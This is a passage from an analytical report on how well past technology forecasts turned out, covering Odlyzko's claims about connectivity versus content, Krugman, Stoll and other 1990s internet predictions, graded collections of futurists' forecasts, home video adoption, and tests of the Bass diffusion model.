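In February 2001, shortly after AOL and Time Warner had merged, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, argued against the whole approach in *Content is Not King*. He wrote that people had always paid more for connectivity than for content, and would continue to do so on the internet. He defined connectivity as communication between particular people, such as letters and telephone calls, and content as material that professionals prepare for large numbers of people, such as films, books and newspapers.

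His oldest evidence was the American post. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95% of the mail by weight but brought in no more than 15% of the revenue. On those figures, a pound of letters earned roughly a hundred times as much as a pound of newspapers. The government deliberately used the profit on letters to spread the news. In Budapest around 1900, subscribers to Telefon Hirmondó, a service that read news and played music over the telephone line, paid 18 forints a year, while an ordinary telephone cost 150. The engineers who planned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to connect people to distant computers. One of the project's leaders wrote in 1967 that messages between users were "not an important motivation", but e-mail soon became the network's most important use.

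Odlyzko compared American spending in 1997. Cinemas took in $7.6 billion and the whole film industry $63 billion, while the telephone industry took in $256 billion. He acknowledged that households spent more on content ($134 billion) than on telephone service ($85 billion). Businesses paid for most of the rest of the telephone industry. He replied that the makers of content keep much of what households spend on it, so only part of that money could pay for a network. This is a good answer to the question of how to finance cables, but a weaker defense of the general claim that people value conversation more than content, because households spent more on content.

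He also overstated the case against some earlier services. He blamed Minitel's disappointing end on poor facilities for communication between users, although Carey and Elton found that chat was one of its most common uses in France.

### How Odlyzko's predictions turned out

Odlyzko made an unusual number of checkable predictions, and most of them follow from treating the internet as the successor to the telephone.

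Odlyzko expected third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which operators were about to build to sell internet access and content, to be used mainly for more voice calls. In Britain in 2000, the average mobile phone was in use for about 4 minutes a day, compared with about 22 minutes of voice calls on a fixed line, so there was plenty of room for more talk. Text messages had grown ninefold in a year, while a system for reading web content on phones had flopped. He thought true wireless broadband would have to wait for the fourth generation.

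He was right for most of the 2000s. The network-equipment maker Ericsson found that mobile networks worldwide carried more data than voice for the first time in December 2009. He had warned that volume is a poor measure of value, and operators still earned most of their money from calls and texts at the time. But smartphones had already brought the web to 3G networks, and 3G users went on to use their phones mainly for data. An operator that followed his advice would have done well for about eight years and then needed to change course quickly.

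Odlyzko's prediction about home connections did worse. Most broadband connections had much faster downloads than uploads, because the companies expected customers to download content. Odlyzko thought that people who mainly wanted to communicate would demand equal speeds both ways, and that homes might therefore need optical fibre sooner than expected. Some fibre companies do now sell connections with equal speeds, but most American homes managed with slower uploads for the next two decades. When the US Federal Communications Commission raised its standard for adequate broadband in 2024, it asked for downloads five times as fast as uploads. Slow uploads could be a nuisance during the surge in video calls in the 2020 pandemic, but evidently not enough of one to make equal speeds the norm.

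Odlyzko was most wrong about streaming. In *Internet TV* (2001) he worked out that the capacity of long-distance networks and hard disks was roughly doubling every year, while the sharpness of television pictures had hardly changed in fifty years. He expected networks to have more than enough capacity for video soon, and households to have more than enough storage. He concluded that people would download films and play them later, as they did with music, and that real-time streaming would be a small part of traffic. He repeated the claim in later slides, calling the idea that streaming would dominate a "persistent mirage".

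Sandvine, a company that measures network traffic, put video at about two-thirds of all internet traffic in 2022, and most of that was streaming. The calculation about capacity was sound, but it showed only that people could store films, and they turned out to prefer streaming. Streaming customers don't have to decide in advance what they will want to watch, and film studios prefer streaming because they don't have to hand over a copy. Odlyzko also assumed that other kinds of data would grow so fast that video would be a small share of the total.

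Odlyzko's engineering predictions were much better. Streaming services send a film as a series of small files, each a few seconds long, which the viewer's device fetches slightly ahead of time. Netflix also keeps copies of its films on servers close to its customers, so that the films don't have to cross the long-distance network each time. Odlyzko had described exactly that arrangement. He also correctly expected television habits to change little for at least ten years. According to the ratings company Nielsen, Americans first spent more time on streaming than on cable television in July 2022.

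He thought telephone companies were making a mistake by investing large sums in content. He was right about several of the biggest deals. According to Carey and Elton, the merger of AOL and Time Warner helped neither company. AT&T bought Time Warner in 2018 for about $85 billion, then spun it off in 2022.

He told his readers to say goodbye to plans for financing the internet with advertising. He meant the network itself, which people do still pay for through monthly bills. But advertising pays for search engines, social networks and a great deal of video, and an investor who applied his remark to websites would have missed the most profitable part of the business. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, put American internet advertising at about $259 billion in 2024, slightly more than the whole telephone industry earned in 1997, before adjusting for a near doubling of prices.

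Two other predictions were more tentative. He thought programs such as Gnutella, which let people copy files directly from each other's computers, might become more important than the web. Such programs carried a great deal of traffic in the 2000s, then lost ground to streaming. He also expected the commercial value of connecting everyone to keep the internet from breaking up into separate networks. Any two computers can still generally exchange e-mail, but the largest messaging apps have mostly not exchanged messages with one another, and the Chinese government blocks many foreign services.

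It is harder to say whether Odlyzko was right that conversation matters more than content, because his way of measuring it no longer works. In later slides he estimated that customers paid about $3,000 per megabyte for text messages and a hundredth of a cent per megabyte for cable television. Today most people send messages at no extra charge through apps such as WhatsApp, which had more than 3 billion users in 2025, and pay separately for films. Those payments favor content, but they leave out the household's internet connection, which is used for both talking and watching. In 2024 Netflix took in about $39 billion worldwide, while Verizon, one of the three big American mobile operators, took in about $135 billion. Connections still earn more than films, as Odlyzko expected, but the bill doesn't show how much of the money people pay in order to talk.

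Much of what people watch also fits neither of Odlyzko's categories. Amateurs make many of the videos on YouTube and TikTok, and strangers watch them in large numbers. Odlyzko expected people to fill their disks with home videos and send them to their mothers, and he thought the line between private and broadcast communication would eventually blur. But he had no earlier technology from which to estimate how much would fall between the two.

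### Krugman's fax machine

In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the technology magazine *Red Herring* that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

His argument was about Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members, since that is roughly how the number of possible connections grows. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, so most of those connections are worthless. Odlyzko rejected the law as well, and with another researcher, Tilly, proposed a different one. Suppose each member values the most useful contact at 1, the next at 1/2, the one after that at 1/3, and so on. In a network of $n$ people, the value to each member is

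$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

and the value of the whole network grows roughly as $n \ln n$. If membership rises from 1 million to 100 million, the value rises about 130-fold. Metcalfe's law would make it 10,000-fold, and a broadcast network, whose value grows in line with its audience, would gain 100-fold.

In the network of 1 million, a member's ten best contacts provide about a fifth of the value, and the great majority of the others are worth almost nothing. So even if Krugman is right that most people have nothing to say to each other, the network could still be valuable, just as a telephone is useful to someone who calls only a dozen people.

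The fax machine was also a poor choice of source. It sends images of documents from one office to another, and a forecaster who knew that would know nearly everything about its effects. By 1998 the internet already carried shops, auctions, newspapers and chat, and people kept finding new uses for it. Its traffic growth did slow, by Odlyzko's estimate, from doubling every three or four months in 1995 and 1996 to doubling once a year from 1997. A forecaster could have mistaken this for the top of an S-curve, even though traffic that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

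When the prediction began to circulate widely in 2013, Krugman said it came from a playful article for *The New York Times Magazine*, written as if by someone looking back a century later. It actually came from a different article, and he later said that he had confused the two, that he had been trying to be provocative, and that he had got it wrong.

### Stoll's newspapers, shops and teachers

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades, was sceptical on different grounds. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, he compared the internet with the institutions that enthusiasts expected it to replace. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change how government worked. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. His local mall, he said, did more business in an afternoon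 than the entire internet did in a month, and the internet had no trustworthy way to pay and no salespeople.

Stoll described the internet of 1995 accurately. When he tried to look up the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, for example, he found hundreds of files and no easy way to sort them. But he was wrong to treat these faults as permanent, as Olsen had done with the personal computer in business. Search engines and online payment improved greatly within about five years, though shopping took longer to move online. Amazon had less than 10% of American book sales six years after its founding, according to Odlyzko, and only about 16% of all American retail sales took place online in 2024. Someone who relied on Stoll's advice about shops would therefore have been safe for several years, but then badly wrong about books, music and newspapers.

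Stoll was right about some things that people rarely quote. He doubted that computers could replace good teachers, and schools still employ them. He also worried that time online would be a poor substitute for meeting people, a concern many others have since shared. By 2010 he was running a small business that sold glass Klein bottles over the internet. When the article resurfaced that year, he called it a howler in an online comment and said that whenever he thought he knew what was happening, he now reminded himself that he might be wrong.

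### Copying machines, bombs and suburbs

Elon University has collected predictions about the internet made between 1990 and 1995, and a page of examples from the collection shows that they came from varied sources. The university chose the examples to illustrate questions in a 2004 survey, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such predictions came true. The examples keep their original wording and dates, which makes them easier to check than most predictions.

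In 1994 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, called the information highway "a gigantic copy machine". He predicted that anything digital would be copied, that every attempt to prevent this would fail, and that copyright law as people knew it would be dead in 50 years, by 2044. File sharing soon bore out his prediction about copying. But cheap subscriptions later persuaded many people to stop copying music and films. Kelly's comparison gave him no reason to expect this, because it didn't cover what people will pay to avoid trouble. He also thought that the law should follow the use of a work instead of the number of copies, and subscription services already pay musicians largely by how often people play their songs.

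In 1995 Senator Patrick Leahy reasoned as a publisher would. He said that owners would not put their work online without better copyright protection, and that a lack of material worth reading would stifle the internet's growth. Writers and publishers soon put vast amounts online for free, and e-mail and chat attracted people anyway. Esther Dyson, a technology writer, predicted more accurately in 1995 that suppliers would multiply and give much of their work away, so creators would have to compete for attention.

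In 1995 Eric Schmidt, then the chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared computer networks to weapons. He said that a criminal with a gun might attack one person, but one with a computer network could attack a million at a time, "like an atomic bomb". He expected viruses to become an extremely serious problem within a few years if nearly all personal computers joined networks. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU e-mail worm reached millions of computers in days. Schmidt was right about the reach of such an attack and roughly right about its timing. The comparison with a bomb was misleading about the damage, because most victims of viruses lose files, money or time.

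Philip Elmer-DeWitt of *Time* worried in 1994 that commerce, pornography and quarrels would drive people into walled communities online, much as city dwellers had moved to the suburbs, and that they would never return to the internet's public spaces. AOL did at first offer its members only selected websites, and much discussion has since moved into private groups and apps that one company controls. But people use these alongside the open web, which is still easy to visit, whereas a family that moves to the suburbs has to give up living in the city. The analogy correctly identified why people would want closed communities but overestimated what they would give up to join them.

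In a 1995 *Wired* article, John Whalen likened an electronic badge to the Panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design that let guards watch every inmate unseen. Roy Want of the Xerox research centre PARC had helped to invent the badge, which sent out a signal every 15 seconds so that detectors in the ceiling could locate its wearer. Want expected each person to have dozens of small devices at home, in the office and in the car, and the detectors to spread to public places. People now carry a phone that can report their location almost anywhere, and governments and advertisers have used such data. Whalen's comparison captured the risk of being watched, but unlike inmates, people can leave their phones at home, and they mostly choose to carry one because it is useful.

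### Errors of size and errors of kind

Each verdict below is labeled with the outcome it applies to: pace, capability or social impact. A dash in the last column means the forecaster had roughly the right use in mind, however large the error.

| Forecast | Source | Error of size | Error of kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videotex forecasters, 1980s: a median of 9 million US homes by 1990 | Newspapers and databases | Pace too high | Customers preferred messages to information |
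| Time Warner, 1993: interactive television in homes by early 1994 | Television | Pace too high | Shopping, banking and news went to the web |
| Smith, 1995: viewers choose their own times within five years | Television | Pace too high | – |
| Odlyzko, 2001: 3G mainly for voice | Telephone | About right to 2009, then capability too low | Smartphone users wanted data |
| Odlyzko, 2001: homes will want links equally fast both ways | Telephone | Pace too high | – |
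| Odlyzko, 2001: streaming will not dominate traffic | Music downloads | Pace too low | People stream films instead of storing them |
| Odlyzko, 2001: television habits change little in ten years | Earlier consumer products | Pace about right | – |
| Odlyzko, 2001: carriers' spending on content is misdirected | Post and telephone | About right | – |
| Odlyzko, 2001: advertising cannot finance the internet | Telephone industry's revenue | About right for networks, too low for services | – |
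| Odlyzko, 2001: the internet stays open | Telephone | Partly right | – |
| Krugman, 1998: no more economic effect than the fax by 2005 | Fax machine | Pace and social impact too low | He judged a network with many uses by a machine with one |
| Stoll, 1995: no replacement for newspapers or shops | Newspapers and shops | Capability and social impact too low | – |
| Kelly, 1994: everything digital will be copied | Copying machine | Capability about right, social impact too high so far | – |
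| Schmidt, 1995: attacks on a million people at a time | Gun and atomic bomb | Capability about right | – |
| Elmer-DeWitt, 1994: retreat into walled communities | Suburbs | Social impact partly right | People use both open and closed spaces |

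## What scored collections of old forecasts show

Several researchers have collected many old forecasts and graded them all by the same rule, rather than relying only on famous failures such as the Picturephone and videotex. Most of these collections mix predictions of every kind, so they measure how well people predict technology in general, which is the baseline product analogies would have to beat.

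### Predicting a technology and predicting its effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as likely to be wrong as predictions of change.

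Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reached a similar conclusion from a wide range of studies. He advised, as quoted in *When Media Are New*, "Hire the cheapest expert", though he thought experts were useful for describing the current state of a field. Such findings can be mistaken. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predictions of when strong AI would arrive could not be distinguished from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed with her.

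The best-known collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technologists and futurists grade the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each judge independently marked every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 ("Okay") or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

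Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other fields, which included defence, aerospace and health. The forecasts that judges rated best included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

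Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, and forecasters only had to expect this to continue. If he is right, they succeeded by following the technology's own trend, without needing the history of an older product. Vague wording probably helped too. "Pervasive business use of computers" gives no number, and businesses were already buying computers in 1967. Nobody could have used the forecast to decide how many computers to build or to predict that families would want them.

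Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant that this many would come true. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between five to one against and five to one on. Those odds imply probabilities of 17 to 83%, so they must have thought every item on the main list more than 83% likely. About 45% were correct, so they were badly overconfident. Elsewhere in the book they insisted that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but the list is hard to read as anything other than predictions.

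Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so it is hard to say whether 45% is good. A study by Parente and Anderson-Parente is easier to interpret. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would have got nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty.

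### Why the success rates differ so much

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much higher score than Wise or Albright. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sets of 1990s publications, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the accuracy of each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. The 38 forecasts on sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found the same advantage for information technology in forecasts made about thirty years earlier.

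Kott and Perconti's test was generous in some ways. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out forecasts too vague to judge. In other ways they were strict, since they read "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will be available". Their list also includes opposite predictions from different writers, such as that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and that no ground or air platform would have one, so at most one of those two could be wholly right.

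Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38 or 39% for shorter periods. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval on either side, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti asked only whether something existed by 2020, so a device that arrived in 2001 would have passed. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, and it suggests that people are considerably better at predicting that a technology will work than at predicting when.

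Both methods also ignore technologies that nobody predicted, a limit that Kott and Perconti acknowledge. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, polled experts about the future. The analyst Benedict Evans reviews their automation forecasts in *Asking the wrong questions*. The experts correctly expected automated air traffic control and computerised taxation. But they thought that household robots, automatic doctors and machine translation would arrive by 1990, while a newspaper faxed to the home might take until 2020. Their list did not include the internet, the mobile phone or the general-purpose computer. Evans argues that they failed to see computing as a platform on which people would build the other things. Grading only the items on the list would miss this error, which was the most important one for anyone trying to understand a general-purpose technology.

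### Home video

A single accuracy figure can also hide errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated how fast the home video recorder would spread and overestimated how much it would change.

*Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services* (Klopfenstein, 1989) collected forecasts for home video players from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and assessed which of their assumptions had proved correct. Klopfenstein chose home video because the market was mature enough to check the forecasts against. According to *When Media Are New*, one doubtful assumption was that the videodisc would beat the cassette because its picture was better. In 1980 the cassette recorder had a five-year head start, thousands of films were available on tape, and it could record. RCA stopped making its disc player in 1984.

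Forecasters then underestimated the winner, the video recorder. Waterman reports in *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* that most industry forecasts in 1983 had recorders reaching at least 25 to 30% of American homes by 1990, and some went as high as 50%. The actual figure was 62.6% of homes with television, or 57.7 million, according to Terra Media's *Predictions from 1982*. The ratings company Nielsen counted 63.1 million, which would be about 68%. The highest forecasts were modestly too low, and the lowest were less than half the actual figure.

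Forecasters could have done better by waiting a year. Waterman's figures show that about 16% of homes had a cassette or disc player by early autumn 1984, and that about half of this growth had come in the previous twelve months. Adding eight percentage points a year gives 64% by autumn 1990, which is almost exactly right. A straight-line projection had badly misled the BBC's William Haley about television, but he made his before the steep part of the S-curve, which these players had already reached by 1984.

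The film industry made both errors in April 1982, when Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified to a committee of Congress. He said that, by Japanese estimates, 30 to 35 million American homes would have video recorders by 1990. The actual number was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. He also warned that home taping would take away film companies' profits from television and other later markets, leading them to make fewer good films.

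Valenti had a reasonable view of what people were doing with video recorders. Waterman notes that owners mainly recorded broadcasts to watch later, and dealers bought 57 million blank cassettes and 9.5 million recorded ones in 1983. But film rental was already becoming a large business, and *When Media Are New* puts sales and rentals of DVDs, the cassette's successor, at $20 billion a year. Valenti treated the recorder as a copying machine and missed that it would also be a new way to sell films.

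Others expected viewers to stop following the networks' schedules, skip the advertisements and make the ratings worthless. Nielsen's figures in the Los Angeles Times' *VCR (Very Cool Revolt)* (1991) show why this had not happened. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| First quarter of | Homes with a recorder (millions) | Recordings per home per month | Total recordings per month (millions) |
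|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 47.5 | 10.3 | 489 |
| 1988 | 51.7 | 10.7 | 553 |
| 1989 | 58.4 | 9.0 | 526 |
| 1990 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 581 |
| 1991 | 67.4 | 7.3 | 492 |

Between 1987 and 1991 the number of homes with a video recorder rose by 42%, but the total number of recordings hardly changed. Paul Lindstrom of Nielsen explained that the people most interested in television bought first, that later buyers used their recorders less, and that people recorded about 40% less after their first year with the machine. By 1991, 11% of the homes with recorders made more than half of all recordings, many of them daytime soap operas. Tape accounted for 14% of the audience of the most-taped soap opera, and rented films took up only a small share of television time.

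Forecasters had wrongly assumed that later buyers would behave like the enthusiastic first ones. As a result, they underestimated how quickly home video would spread and overestimated its social impact. Amara's law fits the second error, since people expected too much change too soon, but not the first. Viewers did eventually stop depending on broadcast schedules, but mostly because of streaming.

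### Market forecasts and expert panels

Home video was an exception among the new media that Carey and Elton examined in *When Media Are New*, where most forecasts were too high. Several predicted a market for products that then had almost no users:

- Link Resources forecast in 1983 that 1.8 million American households would subscribe to direct satellite television by 1985, but the service had no subscribers that year.
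- In 1995 a telecommunications consulting group forecast that 50 to 60% of households would have an "enhanced screen phone", a telephone for getting information online, by 2005. None did.
- Jupiter Communications forecast in 1997 that smart cards, a more advanced kind of credit card, would account for 10% of online transactions by the end of 1998. They accounted for almost none.

Carey and Elton know of no published forecast that a new media product would fail, although most such products do. They attribute much of this to incentives. Research firms get attention from dramatic numbers, and the people who commission a forecast are usually promoting the product and need to persuade investors. Carey and Elton also know of several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a cautious study. Some of the over-optimism in published forecasts was therefore probably not caused by the use of analogies.

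Panels of independent experts might avoid some of this bias. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's average and revise, usually for three to five rounds, until their estimates come close together. Carey and Elton compared a 1994 Delphi study's forecasts of how widely people would adopt several new media by 2005 with actual American figures for that year. The comparison is loose because the panel came from Europe, North America and Asia and the study did not separate its forecasts by country, so a forecast could have been right for the average country and wrong for the United States. Carey and Elton say they know of no evidence confirming the accuracy of Delphi forecasts of demand for new media.

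Agreement within a panel is weak evidence because the method encourages people to move towards the average. It can also be hard to say who the experts are. Carey and Elton suggest that experts in human behaviour might have been more useful than engineers for the picture telephone in the 1960s, but it was unclear which kind of behaviour they should have studied.

Results from TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, are more encouraging. Its forecasters estimate when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to a 2013 report by Halal, cited by Kott and Perconti, forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by about three years in one direction and one in the other. That is a good result for predictions of how quickly technologies are adopted, although the project apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

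### Grading the futurists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made unusually many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so his forecasts are often graded. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a scale from "true" to "false". Of the marks given by nine volunteers Armstrong had recruited himself, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

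Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that graders marked 52% of them plainly false, and that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Some of Kurzweil's software and hardware predictions came true a few years late, so he might score higher if graded later.

Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade the predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions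 about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Writer | All predictions correct | About technology itself | About technology in the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
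| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted the economy and culture less accurately than technology itself. Wise found the same pattern for the years before 1940. Some of these samples are small, but the gap would be unlikely to appear in all three by chance.

Leech (2022) concludes in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov and Clarke have nearly equal scores, but Karnofsky was more impressed by Asimov because Asimov's correct predictions seemed less obvious. In 1964, for instance, he predicted that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to read documents and books as well as to see callers. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

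These percentages depend on choices graders make before they look at any facts. Arb's researchers marked 14 of Asimov's 66 predictions as ambiguous. His accuracy is 44% if those are left out, 35% if they count as wrong, and 56% if they count as right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the researchers gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Assuming a different date could change a prediction's grade from right to wrong.

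Graders also differ over what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil scores one out of two if the halves are counted separately, and zero out of one if they are counted together. Splitting predictions can also make a collection seem to hold more evidence than it does. Ten predictions about faster computers will mostly succeed or fail together, so they provide little more information than one.

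Vague wording causes further disagreement. Albright's judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts to home receivers but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kurzweil tended to call things typical when others would have called them common. Graders will be more generous if they know what he meant or know of an obscure product that fits his description. Graders also differ on whether to forgive a prediction that comes true two years late.

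Grading forecasts by machine still requires judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's language model o1 to find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. It found between 12 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a representative run, ten of the predictions it found matched ones that Arb's researchers had found, and seven of those ten got the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement was not independent.

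### Which forecasts rested on an analogy

Albright sorted forecasts by field, Kott and Perconti by type of military system, and Arb's researchers by subject and difficulty. None of them sorted by whether the forecaster had reasoned from an earlier product, and in some cases the information needed to do so is probably lost. Kott and Perconti reworded their 81 forecasts as plain assertions, which removed any reasons given with them. Karnofsky describes the three writers' predictions as casual, with little or no reasoning given.

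Kurzweil's method is known. He extends a single exponential curve that he thinks biological evolution, early technology and computing all follow, rather than comparing products. His poor results are evidence against extending that curve so confidently into every field, but not against product analogies.

Most of the forecasts that clearly started from an existing product are in *When Media Are New*. Carey and Elton describe a common method in which the forecaster estimates the size of an existing market and assumes the new product will win a share of it. Some videotex forecasters used this method. Other forecasters estimated demand for teleconferencing as a percentage of business meetings, and demand for video on demand as a percentage of spending on cable television and video rentals.

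A forecast that a new product will take a small share of a large existing market can look cautious and still be too high. If satellite television had taken just 10% of what Americans spent on cable and videocassettes by 1996, it would have earned $4 billion, but the calculation doesn't rule out a share of zero. The method can also forecast too low when the existing market is small. Carey and Elton say it would have done so for digital music players, because few people owned portable players before, and for mobile phones in developing countries, which had few landlines.

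Many analysts also expected film studios to license films for video on demand on the same terms and timetable as for Blockbuster, the video rental chain. Some studios held back because they feared losing part of the $20 billion a year they made from DVDs. The comparison with rental shops made sense from the viewer's side, but it left out the studios' reasons for treating the two differently.

Evans also cites a 1990 report by the research firm TeleGeography on new uses for the telephone network. Its forecasters correctly expected homes to have computers that exchanged data across borders. They concluded that there would be more international telephone calls as a result, and considered how national telephone companies should charge one another for them. In fact the data moved to the internet, which now carries telephone calls as well. This is an error of kind, since the forecasters were right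 about what people would do but assumed that exchanging data would work like a telephone call.

We can't estimate an error rate from these examples because Carey and Elton, like Evans, chose them to illustrate mistakes. Waterman reports the 1983 forecasts for video recorders without the reasoning behind them, so they don't help either. Klopfenstein's review comes closest to what we need because he examined each forecast's assumptions as well as its result.

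Even if these collections recorded the method behind each forecast, comparing success rates would not show which method works better. Forecasters tend to use analogies for products too new to have sales figures, which are the hardest to forecast. Trends are available for technologies that are already improving steadily, as computers were in 1967. If analogies were right 30% of the time and trends 60%, the difference might come entirely from the difficulty of the questions. A fair comparison would need forecasters to use both methods on the same questions.

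## Tests of analogy as a forecasting method

A few researchers have compared several forecasting methods on the same questions. Their tests on products mostly use the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969. The model turns an analogy into a forecast for every year.

### The Bass model

The model covers only people who will buy the product sooner or later. The chance, per year, that someone who hasn't yet bought will do so is

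$$p + qF(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The coefficient of innovation, $p$, is the chance that people buy because of advertising or news reports, whatever anyone else has done. The coefficient of imitation, $q$, sets how much that chance rises as others buy, for example because friends recommend the product. The third number, $m$, is the size of the market, meaning how many people will eventually buy.

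Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, gives average values of $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$, from a 1990 review of earlier studies. At launch, an eventual buyer's chance of buying is therefore 3% a year. Once half the market has bought, the chance for each remaining person is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. This chance keeps growing as more people buy, but the number of people left to buy keeps shrinking. Sales rise at first, then fall once the second effect outweighs the first. They peak after

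$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

years. With the average values, that is ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6 years. For an illustrative slower product with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.20$, it is ln(20)/0.21, or about 14 years. The share of eventual buyers who own the product after $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + (q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

| Years after launch | Share who have bought, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 | Share who have bought, p = 0.01 and q = 0.20 |
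|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 81% | 25% |
| 15 | 97% | 52% |

Suppose a company expects 60 million homes to buy its product eventually. The first curve gives about 20 million owners after five years, and the second gives about 5 million. The company would need very different factories in the two cases, and the forecasts differ only because $p$ and $q$ come from different older products.

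Before launch there are no sales from which to estimate these numbers, so the forecaster fits the curve to the sales history of an older product, keeps its $p$ and $q$, and estimates $m$ separately from a survey, population figures or managers' judgement. Albers writes that the forecaster can use the single most similar product, average the published values for many products, or give several products different weights. One researcher related $p$ and $q$ to features such as whether a product saves time or makes a good gift, but the predictions were not very satisfactory when she checked them.

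Borrowing is difficult because the three numbers depend on each other and on when the sales history ends. Albers cites a study in which, on average, the estimate of $m$ rose by 5%, $q$ fell by 10% and $p$ rose by 15% when extra years of data raised the last recorded number of adopters by 10%. Two forecasters could therefore borrow different curves from the same older product if their sales histories ended in different years.

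### A test on consumer electronics

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran the most thorough test of this method in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*. Using a trade association's records of American sales, they forecast sales of 21 products that appeared from 1996 on, such as digital cameras and smartphones, by analogy with 23 products that went on sale before 1995, including the video recorder and the fax machine. They used the older products' sales only up to 1995. The newer products had 210 annual sales figures between them.

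They measured each forecast's average error as a percentage of the product's average annual sales. If a product sold a million units in an average year, an error of 50% means the forecasts were off by an average of 500,000 units.

| Where $p$ and $q$ came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| Published averages for 13 older electronics products | 103% |
| Published averages for nine older electronics products | 69% |
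| One of the 23 older products, picked at random | 69% |
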